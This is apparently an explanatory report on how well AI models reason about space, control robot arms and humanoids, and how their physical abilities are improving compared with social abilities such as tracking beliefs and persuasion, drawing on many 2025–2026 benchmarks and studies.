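Models do worse than people on spatial questions even when they get the scene in words, which suggests that poor vision isn't the only reason they fail. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned scenes into written descriptions that include distances and angles. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5% on about 3,900 questions, compared with 74.4% for people and 27.3% for guessing. Its human-normalized score was about 0.68, where 0 is guessing and 1 is human performance.

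| Share correct (%), scenes described in words | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Mental rotation | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Spatial puzzles, such as assembling Lego | 34.0 | 93.0 |

Perspective-taking had been one of the largest gaps between models and people in the tests with pictures. When the scene was described in words, Gemini 3 Flash did as well as people, which suggests that much of the usual difficulty lies in working out the layout from the images. Mental rotation and puzzles remained hard, so reasoning is part of the problem too. SpinBench also suggests this, because models made mistakes about the view from other positions even when the question stated in words how the objects were arranged from the front.

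The comparison is imperfect. AI models wrote many of the descriptions, and although the researchers checked them, some may omit details that a picture would show. People are not used to reading a room as a list of positions, so their score is probably lower than it would be with pictures. The test also left out questions that require measuring something in the image, the kind on which the newest models are weakest.

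GST-Bench instead makes the scene easier to see. Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.1 at giving the armchair's direction when the armchair was out of view, barely above the 17.3 for guessing. It scored 61.2 when a single picture showing the armchair replaced the video. It could judge a single picture fairly well but could not combine several minutes of video into one map. The smaller open models stayed near or below the guessing score in most of these easier versions, so they also had trouble seeing the scene.

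Training can reduce this weakness. After training on similar questions about other homes, a small open model raised its overall test score from 25.9 to 53.5, passing Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gain probably came from training on the same question format, and the model still scored well below people.

For the newest models, the best evidence is an analysis of 8,573 wrong answers to Humanity's Sixth Sense. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. In 41%, it failed to infer something the picture did not directly show. Only 5% were errors of logic, where the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. The boundary between the first two groups is debatable. About half of the second group came from missing a decisive visual cue, which could easily count as a failure to see. But the second group also includes inferences that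 could just as easily count as reasoning, such as working out that there must be a hidden block under the top one.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-6 Astra generally did better when it reasoned longer, but its score on questions about earlier events fell by 14 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the second of four levels to the third.

Humanity's Sixth Sense got a larger improvement by giving models software for inspecting the images over many steps, which reduced failures from 944 to 759. The models found cues they had missed and recognized objects they had misidentified. But one kind of error, treating two things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space, only fell from 102 cases to 101. Zooming in on a flat image doesn't restore its depth, which people seem to infer from long experience of how such scenes are arranged.

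Poor vision limits social modeling too. Humanity's Sixth Sense includes questions about people, such as why someone stops running after a bus, and 21 of the 25 models did worst on this category. GPT-6 Astra got 46.1% of the social questions right and 53.6% of the physical and spatial ones, while people got 89.1% and 94.9%. On questions about what people in the pictures thought or intended, models again failed most often because they missed a visual cue. The strong results on belief tests and persuasion came from text, where someone has already described what matters. Models are not clearly better at social reasoning than at physical reasoning when they have to watch people instead of reading about them.

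## Can AI systems act in the physical world?

At the end of 2026, the best language models could nearly always get a robot arm to pick up a rigid object and put it somewhere else. They were much less reliable when a task depended on precise contact, such as pushing in a plug, or on handling something soft. They were also slow, and could spend an hour on a job that takes a person less than a minute. Robots built or trained for one kind of work did better at it, and some were already in commercial use.

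### Two ways to run a robot

Developers can train a robot policy on demonstrations. To teach a robot to put bananas in a bowl, for example, a person steers it through the task by remote control, typically hundreds of times, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robot records what its cameras see and how the person moves it. Developers then train a model to predict the person's next movement from the current picture and the instruction.

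When the robot works alone, the policy takes in a picture and the words "put the banana in the bowl" and outputs a few numbers for the gripper's next position and angle. The robot moves slightly, takes a new picture and repeats this until the banana is in the bowl. The policy doesn't need a written plan. It has learned how people moved in similar scenes, so it may struggle with a scene that looks very different.

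The other way is to connect a general language model to the cameras and let it direct the arm. To put a block in a bowl, the model first finds both objects in the picture and estimates their positions. It then writes code that moves the gripper above the block, lowers it and closes it. Ordinary software works out how far each joint must turn, so the model only has to choose where the gripper goes. The model then checks a new picture. If the gripper closed two centimeters too far to the left and missed the block, the model corrects its estimate and tries again. Once the block is in the gripper, the model moves the gripper over the bowl, opens it and checks the result.

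Developers can combine a language model with software that controls a robot. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Other software had to carry out each step, and producing the movements turned out to be harder than planning the steps.

### The record up to the summer of 2026

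In early tests, language models had trouble with physical tasks even when they didn't have to control a robot arm. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, models made the high-level decisions for a simple wheeled robot doing errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people.

Dedicated systems were more advanced, but only at particular jobs. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews what robots could do without human control by February 2026.

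| Task | Best evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed, and roboticists put the reliability of such systems above 99% | A fixed arm in an area without people |
| Folding towels | DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 for commercial clients, who accepted 99% | Simple, uniform items |
| Folding clothes | Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans | At least ten times slower than a person on jeans |
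| Loading a dishwasher | Figure's humanoid loaded dishes, added detergent and started the wash, about 40% slower than a person | No small cutlery, and no test in a new kitchen |
| Using a key | Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door, about five times slower than a person | No test on other locks |
| Cooking a simple meal | Robots fried meat and made a sandwich | No robot had made pasta or a salad |

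Several of these results come from companies' own demonstrations, which tend to show a robot at its best. Rivière and Denain were mainly concerned with transfer, which is whether a robot that has learned a task in one place can do it with new objects or in a new room. Few companies had tested this. A household robot has to cope when someone buys new pans, whereas a warehouse can be designed around its robots. Moving around was much easier than handling objects, because a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass.

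Two Anthropic studies from mid-2026 measured what general models could contribute. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to program a four-legged robot to do tasks that teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had tried the year before. Claude took under 10 minutes in total on four tasks, such as connecting to the robot's sensors. The faster human team, which had help from an older Claude model, took 181 minutes.

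But most of this was software work. The final task was to write a program that made the robot fetch a beach ball. Claude's program could get the robot behind the ball but couldn't control where the ball went. The employees' programs also failed, although with practice the employees could nudge the ball home by steering the robot manually.

The second study, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), found that results depended heavily on how a model was connected to the robot. When models told a simulated arm how to move its gripper in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview the highest. The models did far better when they instead supervised a trained policy called MolmoAct and could accept, adjust or replace each movement it proposed.

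The models still did worse than MolmoAct did on its own, because they overrode good movements. But the strongest models sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. These results are roughly what one would expect if the models knew what a task required but were clumsy at doing it.

Much of the difficulty was in judging position. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor that they could place on a camera image to read off the object and distance at that point. The cursor raised Mythos Preview's success at controlling the arm from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. Depth maps of the whole scene made little difference.

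Real robots failed in similar ways. While looking for a table, Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent a robot dog charging at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a trash can as safely off to the left and walked the robot into it.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within weeks, people had used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that cost about $150, and it had briefly ranked above policies made for robots to lead RoboDojo, a simulated test of robot control. Williams notes that earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions, while Astra was good at specifying exactly where the gripper should move.

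The RoboCurve project tests language models on real robot arms. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The bowl is much wider than the block, so the model can be off by a few centimeters. The puzzle piece has to be almost exactly aligned, and the last part of the movement depends on how the piece touches the edge of the slot.

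In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra controlled the robot directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. Seeing the result of each movement seems to matter a great deal.

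The difference between these figures and the 5.5% from July can't all be credited to the model, because the robots, tasks and control software changed too. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, made a better comparison by giving two versions of the model the same 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% in November. The newer model could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before on this test. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

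### A humanoid that can play the piano but not load a dishwasher

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed AA-Robotics, a test with real robot arms. A month later it added AA-Robotics-Sim, which it describes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). In this second test, language models write and run code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

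A model gets five practice rounds at each of ten tasks and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then makes ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Full success earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer.

| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

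GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of its 70 attempts at the other tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking into a package. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

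Many people would expect the opposite results, since most adults can load a dishwasher and few can play a melody they have just been given. A toy piano suits a language model because its keys stay in a fixed arrangement. Once the model has found the keyboard, it can write code that presses the right keys in order. Laundry and dishes are difficult even when the model knows what to do, because laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and a dish has to pass between the parts of a rack without slipping out of the robot's hand.

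Performance on the dishwasher task also depends heavily on the kind of system. Figure's humanoid had loaded a real dishwasher at a reasonable speed months earlier. That was a company demonstration in one kitchen, with a system developed for the robot, so it isn't a direct comparison. But it shows that a humanoid robot is physically capable of the task, and that the language models failed largely at controlling the robot.

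### From simulation to real robots

A study led by the Chinese company SenseTime, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation and on real machines. In simulation, the model scored above 95% on a group of standard kitchen and tabletop tests and on a standard test with a humanoid robot. It scored 81.9% on RoboDojo.

The researchers gave the AI system two kinds of help. First, it could study recorded demonstrations of each task beforehand and prepare notes, pictures and code for itself. This raised its success rate on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. The researchers justified this help on the grounds that dedicated policies learn from the same recordings. Second, in most tests it could take up to ten times as many steps as the rules normally allow. This roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, because it could notice a failed grasp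 and try again.

On real robots, the AI system had only written guidance from people, with no demonstrations, and usually had an hour for each attempt. It could control all eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, but its success varied widely by task.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
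| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small. A robot that could insert a plug 24% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 11 times in a row. The real tests also removed the demonstrations and used different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the move from simulation alone. Still, 17 out of 18 is a good result for a model working without demonstrations, and it suggests that success at moving rigid objects carries over from simulation.

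The extra steps carry over less well to real robots, because failures in a simulator have no lasting consequences and the simulation pauses while the model computes. The normal step limits on RoboDojo allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. A real robot would have to wait during those 55 minutes, and any object it dropped would not be reset.

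To show this in practice, the researchers built a simulated apartment where time keeps running. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg was charred. In another run, it opened a refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. These few selected episodes don't give a failure rate, but most existing tests would miss both problems.

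GPT-6 Astra also showed some evidence of resourcefulness on real robots. To put a flower in a vase, a two-armed robot held the stem in one gripper, which hid the mouth of the vase from that arm's camera. GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then put the flower in. With only one arm, it couldn't get that view, and it dropped the flower beside the vase. People who steer robots can see the scene for themselves, so they rarely use a camera this way. A policy trained on their demonstrations would therefore have little chance to learn it.

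### What still limits robots

Contact is hard partly because cameras show it poorly. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra treated a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the image. The peg was not through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. Before letting go, a person would feel that the mug wasn't supported.

Touch sensors might help, but they don't seem essential. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to use a key and spread peanut butter from video demonstrations, without sensing force. The demonstrations may contain the small corrections that physical contact requires, which would be hard to write down. If so, lack of practice limits a general model more than lack of touch does.

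Speed is a problem mainly for tasks that can't wait. Keeping a legged robot balanced by directly commanding its joints would take about 83 commands per second, while the language models that Berman and colleagues tested could give one every few seconds. A separate controller can handle balance, and the SenseTime-led team used one in a real humanoid that picked things up. But the humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model, and moving one object took over an hour. Dedicated robots are faster, though Rivière and Denain found they were still typically three to ten times slower than people. Being slow matters less for tasks like folding laundry, which a robot can do while its owner is out.

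Costs also add up. Toropov paid about $5 for each attempt by GPT-6 Astra. In the SenseTime-led study, the simplest long tasks used about a million tokens (the small pieces of text and images that a model processes), which cost around $1. Harder ones used about nine million, or about $9 at the same rate, and few people would pay that and wait two hours for a robot to rearrange a few objects.

The longer a job is, the more reliable a robot must be at each step. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and the robot can't undo a mistake. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole chore succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. Systems that can notice and fix their mistakes succeed more often than this, which is why GPT-6 Astra gained so much from extra steps, but some mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone.

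Finally, robot hardware wears out, overheats and runs out of power. A finger joint on one robot hand reached 62°C after repeated attempts to grasp something, and another robot had to stop both times it tried to collect flowers because its torso overheated. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. By failing less often, a smarter model could avoid some of these problems but not all of them.

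### Will general models replace dedicated policies?

Roboticists disagree about whether a general model will eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Chong Zhang, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could be good at both. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board. A robot would therefore need a smaller model for when its internet connection failed.

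The strongest argument for general models is that one model works on many robots without new training. A company that relies on dedicated policies may have to collect demonstrations for each new task, with someone steering the robot through every one. General models also benefit from work outside robotics. By November 2026 they held the top two places in the Robot Intelligence Index, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), although most tasks on real robots were still unsolved.

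In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall in RoboColiseum, a simulated competition, and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%, a negligible difference. The general models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four general models that took part lost to Paimon, a dedicated policy, at general handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

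The same report describes a model that recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The model could make the movement and lacked only practical knowledge that a person would take for granted. Problems like this may be easier to fix than problems with fine contact.

The software around a model also matters. GPT-6 Astra got a block into a box in all four layouts tried when the software gave it a record of its earlier actions. Without the record, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block but repeated the same failed attempt to place it.

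For now, the two approaches work best together. The SenseTime-led team compared several arrangements on RoboDojo, using Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as the dedicated policy.

| Arrangement | Success rate (%) | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviewing π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7 | 9.6 |
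| GPT-6 Astra reviewing π0.5's movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.2 | 19.3 |

Having GPT-6 Astra set goals for π0.5 without checking its movements did not help, and the success rate was 5.8%. GPT-6 Astra helped when it reviewed each proposed movement before the robot made it.

In July, supervision was found to make MolmoAct worse, which seems to conflict with this result. MolmoAct was already good at the familiar tasks, so its supervisors had little room to improve it and could easily make it worse, while π0.5 failed at most of RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra is probably also a better supervisor than the models tested in July. A general model is most useful on tasks that a policy can't handle well, and a household robot would often face such tasks.

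Whether the combination lasts depends largely on how quickly large models become fast and cheap enough to monitor every movement, and on whether they can learn to handle physical contact without large numbers of demonstrations. Progress on the first seems likely, since much of the delay is computing time. The plug and the puzzle piece are better tests of the second. Even if general models fail these tests for years, they could still build simulations and generate training data for the policies that pass.

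## Which side is improving faster?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems were getting better at controlling robots faster than at any social task with a usable record. The evidence from the two or three years before that doesn't show which side was improving faster. Self-driving improved slowly and many other skills improved quickly, while the social tests either hit a ceiling or changed too much from year to year to measure a rate of improvement.

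### Why the two sides have no common unit

Suppose that in a year, a chatbot's persuasive effect rises from 6 points to 12 on a 100-point scale of agreement, while a robot's success rate at folding shirts rises from 10% to 20%. The two systems haven't necessarily improved equally, even though both numbers doubled. The robot's rate can double only twice more, because it can't exceed 100%. The chatbot's limit depends on its listeners. If their average agreement starts at 40, the effect can't exceed 60 points, and the practical limit is surely lower because some people won't change their minds. There is also no reason to think the chatbot's 6 extra points took as much progress as the robot's 10.

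Human-normalized scores, time horizons and the odds of beating a fixed rival each avoid part of this problem, but they don't all lead to the same answer.

### Scores relative to people

The most direct way to measure the rate of improvement is to give the same test to older and newer models. Two of the tests described earlier have results for both. On FANToM, which tests whether models can track who knows what in a conversation, GPT-4 scored 0.14 (human-normalized) in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored about 0.77 in 2026. On Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests whether models can produce floor plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, scored 0.45 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1.00 in October.

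The physical score gained 0.55 in about eight months, while the social score took three years to gain 0.63. At face value, the physical score rose three to four times as fast. But the two periods barely overlap, and AI may have improved faster at everything in 2026. Running FANToM on models from late 2026 would be an easy way to check.

Scores from different tests can't be combined into one series. *ToMBench* (2024), a broad set of theory-of-mind questions, reported 75.3% for GPT-4 and 86.1% for people. Assuming that guessing would score about 25%, GPT-4's normalized score was 0.82. Its normalized score on the stories about nested beliefs was 0.96 in January 2024. GPT-4 therefore scored 0.14, 0.82 and 0.96 on three social tests within about a year, and the choice of test affected scores more than several years of progress did. Someone who compared GPT-4 on ToMBench with GPT-5.5 on FANToM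 would conclude that models had become slightly worse at understanding people.

CogToM covers the most models. Scores on it rose from about 50% in July 2023 to over 80% in late 2025, but this overstates progress at the frontier because the first score is from Llama 2, and the much stronger GPT-4 already existed. Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to draft most of the questions, then revised or dropped those where its answers differed from people's. That may have helped GPT-5.1 a little, although Qwen3-Max did about as well without this advantage.

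*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested versions of Olmo 2 saved at different points in training. The model got better at tracking events in a story before it got better at false-belief questions. Models did better than chance on the belief questions only after seeing orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime, and small changes in wording could still cause errors. The results suggest that this ability grows gradually with size and training, but they can't be converted into a yearly rate.

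### Persuasion has a record but no trend line

AI appears to have improved steadily against human persuaders, from mixed results to victories over champions, but the details make it hard to say how fast.

| AI model | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), with personal data about its opponents | Ordinary debaters | More persuasive in 64.4% of the debates that weren't ties |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Experienced debaters | Judged the winner of 51.2% of debates |
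| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | People paid to persuade | 7.6 percentage points more quiz takers chose the assigned answer |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others (2025–26) | Elite debaters | Moved opinions 4.6 points further |

Each row uses a different measure, so the results shouldn't be plotted on one graph. Researchers also chose stronger opponents over time. Nobody had GPT-4 argue against world champions in the same format, so it is unclear how much of the apparent progress came from better AI and how much from more ambitious experiments.

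The later of two GPT-4o versions released about seven months apart was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is the closest thing to a repeated measurement. At that rate, the effect would grow by 12 points in two years, but this projection is little more than a guess because it rests on two models from one company. Scale alone would give slower growth, about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase. AI also lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their speed and length, so a rising persuasive effect could partly reflect faster, longer replies instead of better social modeling.

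There is even less evidence of how fast other social abilities are improving. The studies of digital twins and of bargaining with business students each measured performance at a single point in time, and HOPToM, the hardest test of nested beliefs, appeared only in October 2026.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, popularized the time horizon as a way to track progress on software tasks. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields. It estimated how long each task in nine existing benchmarks would take a person, then fitted a curve relating task length to a model's chance of success. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of length typically multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

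For driving, METR instead used crowdsourced records of how far Teslas drove themselves before the driver had to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If drivers take over once an hour on average, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, the car has a 50% chance of driving itself without a takeover for 60 × ln 2, or about 42 minutes, which is its time horizon.

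By early 2025, horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The self-driving horizon was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3-fold in two years, while a software horizon that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold.

This is the best evidence that physical abilities improve slowly, but it is narrow. Tesla drivers may have used the system mainly where they trusted it, and METR thought Waymo, which didn't publish comparable data, was probably far ahead.

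Another part of the comparison suggests that poor physical precision doesn't always mean slow progress. When AI systems operated a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. OSWorld, one of these tests, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures it examined, often after the system had planned the task correctly. Robots fail in much the same way. Yet horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for programming, though roughly two years behind.

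The comparison included no social task. METR noted that it mostly left out the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A time horizon may also be the wrong measure for much of social life, where guessing why a friend has gone quiet takes seconds whether the reason is obvious or subtle. The measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and METR found that this was barely true of questions about videos.

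METR's later work has not filled these gaps. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, re-estimated the software trend with more tasks and found a doubling every 89 days since 2024. The older tasks had given 109 days, so the choice of tasks alone changed the rate noticeably. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still referred readers to the 2025 study for other fields after a May 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. The comparison with driving therefore still uses data from before the recent jump in robot control.

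Even within software, the same proportional gain in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises also differs between fields, that could explain some of the difference between driving and software.

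### Odds of beating a fixed rival

The strongest evidence for rapid physical progress comes from Playground, a firm that sells robot evaluations and so benefits from interest in them. Its Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many robot benchmarks into ratings like those of chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the odds that one system will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

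odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and every 120 points or so doubles the odds. The fixed rival is π0, a robot policy that led the index in October 2024 with a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, has a rating of 2051. That is about 800 points higher, which means odds of roughly 100 to 1.

Playground calculates that the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but about every five weeks from September 2026. Progress was uneven before September too. From August 2025 to August 2026, the odds grew only 2.4-fold, or one doubling every nine or ten months.

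A policy can beat its rivals almost every time by only a small margin, so GPT-6.2 Astra could have its rating and still finish only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots. Playground's other figures are closer to practical ability, and they also show a sharp acceleration. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, the leader made no measurable progress in the year to August, and then its odds rose 21-fold.

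A separate test supports the claim of fast progress. On XDOF's 16 two-armed tasks, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The odds of success increased from about 0.24 to 0.70 in the 11 weeks between the two releases, doubling roughly every seven weeks.

On FANToM, the odds of getting every answer about a scenario right rose about 15-fold in three years, which by the same calculation is a doubling roughly every nine months. The table compares these rates.

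| Ability | What doubled | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Time horizon | 2024 to late 2025 | 3 months |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Time horizon | Up to early 2025 | 20 months |
| Robot control | Odds of outscoring π0 | Aug. 2025–Aug. 2026 | 9 to 10 months |
| Robot control | Odds of outscoring π0 | Sept.–Nov. 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Two-armed robot tasks | Odds of success | Sept.–Nov. 2026 | 7 weeks |
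| Tracking who knows what | Odds of a perfect answer set | 2023–2026 | About 9 months |
| Persuasion | No consistent measure | 2024–2026 | Unknown |

The rows track the doubling of different quantities, so only large differences between them mean much. Before September 2026, robot control and tracking who knows what look to be improving at about the same rate. In the autumn figures, robot control improves five to eight times faster than that, too large a change for the difference in units to explain. But the FANToM figure is a three-year average, so it could hide a recent acceleration in tracking who knows what.

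### Is this just better programming?

The newest leading models control robots much better than their coding skill predicts. General models usually control robots by writing code, and across 21 language models in Playground's index, robot skill mostly tracked coding skill, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But when Playground fitted a trend to models released before October 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 190 points above it. At 382 points, the odds are about nine times what coding skill would suggest. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction barely changed the result.

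This wasn't an inevitable effect of newer models. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points.

Playground argues that AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't establish this. Better vision could also produce the same pattern, since coding benchmarks mostly don't measure vision. Either way, the acceleration seems to involve something particular to physical tasks, and there is no reason to assume that social abilities began improving faster too.

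### A projection and its assumptions

Playground extends both of its trends by a year, starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks.

| | Hardest tasks finished | Time per finished task | Model cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | $115 |
| A year later, at the two-year pace | About 1 in 4 | About 12 minutes | About $46 |
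| A year later, at the pace since September | About 9 in 10 | About 3 minutes | About $12 |

The savings come entirely from failing less often. Each success now requires about ten attempts, so one attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. If nearly every attempt worked, a finished task would cost little more than that. The projection doesn't assume that models will become faster or cheaper, which may be too cautious.

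The fast projection is very bold in another respect. Doubling every five weeks for a year would multiply the odds of beating π0 more than 1,300-fold, while doubling every five months would multiply them about fivefold. The fast projection also assumes that higher ratings will keep leading to more finished tasks. They might not if the remaining tasks need something that better models can't supply, such as a gripper with a sense of touch.

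### What could distort the comparison

Test ceilings make AI's social progress look slower than it is. Tong and colleagues found average scores of 90 to 100% on many questions of the kinds used in earlier theory-of-mind tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Using odds helps somewhat, because going from 90% to 95% correct more than doubles the odds of a correct answer while adding only 5 points to the score. But if the official answer to one question in 20 is wrong, a perfect model will score 95% and appear to stop improving. Robots started with low scores and have had plenty of room to improve.

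Companies have probably also invested unevenly in the two abilities. If they did begin serious training for robot control in 2026, part of the jump came from starting work on a neglected problem, and the easiest gains may soon run out. A similar effort could speed up progress in modeling people, since post-training aimed at persuasion has already made a small Llama model much more persuasive. The measured rates therefore reflect what companies have chosen to work on as well as how hard each ability is to develop.

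The choice of tests can bias the measured rate of improvement in either direction. When researchers pick tasks because robots fail at them, scores start near zero and can only go up. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots that he expected to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American. But a new test built around other failures can make the same systems look incapable. Robots' Last Exam, launched on November 28, 2026, uses real workplace tasks such as making milk tea and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on its robot-control portion, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). That was 11 days after the release that took the index to 100 to 1.

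METR worried about the opposite bias, that people build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Benchmarks are also usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. Robotics also has few benchmarks that are kept up to date, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* in the newsletter itcanthink. Playground has to link many tests with different entrants to get a rating that runs over two years.

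Progress on benchmarks may not carry over to real work at the same rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete, derived from METR's software benchmark, with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Nobody has made the same calculation for robots, but homes and workplaces vary at least as much as research projects do, so the gap may be large there too. Results on persuasion also differ between arranged conversations and ordinary use.

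### How much weight can three months bear?

The five-week doubling time depends heavily on two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days. That was nearly three-quarters of the three-month gain. For most of the autumn before those releases, the leader's odds against π0 stayed near 20 to 1. A trend line drawn in early November would have been much flatter, and it would flatten again if the top rating rose little over the winter.

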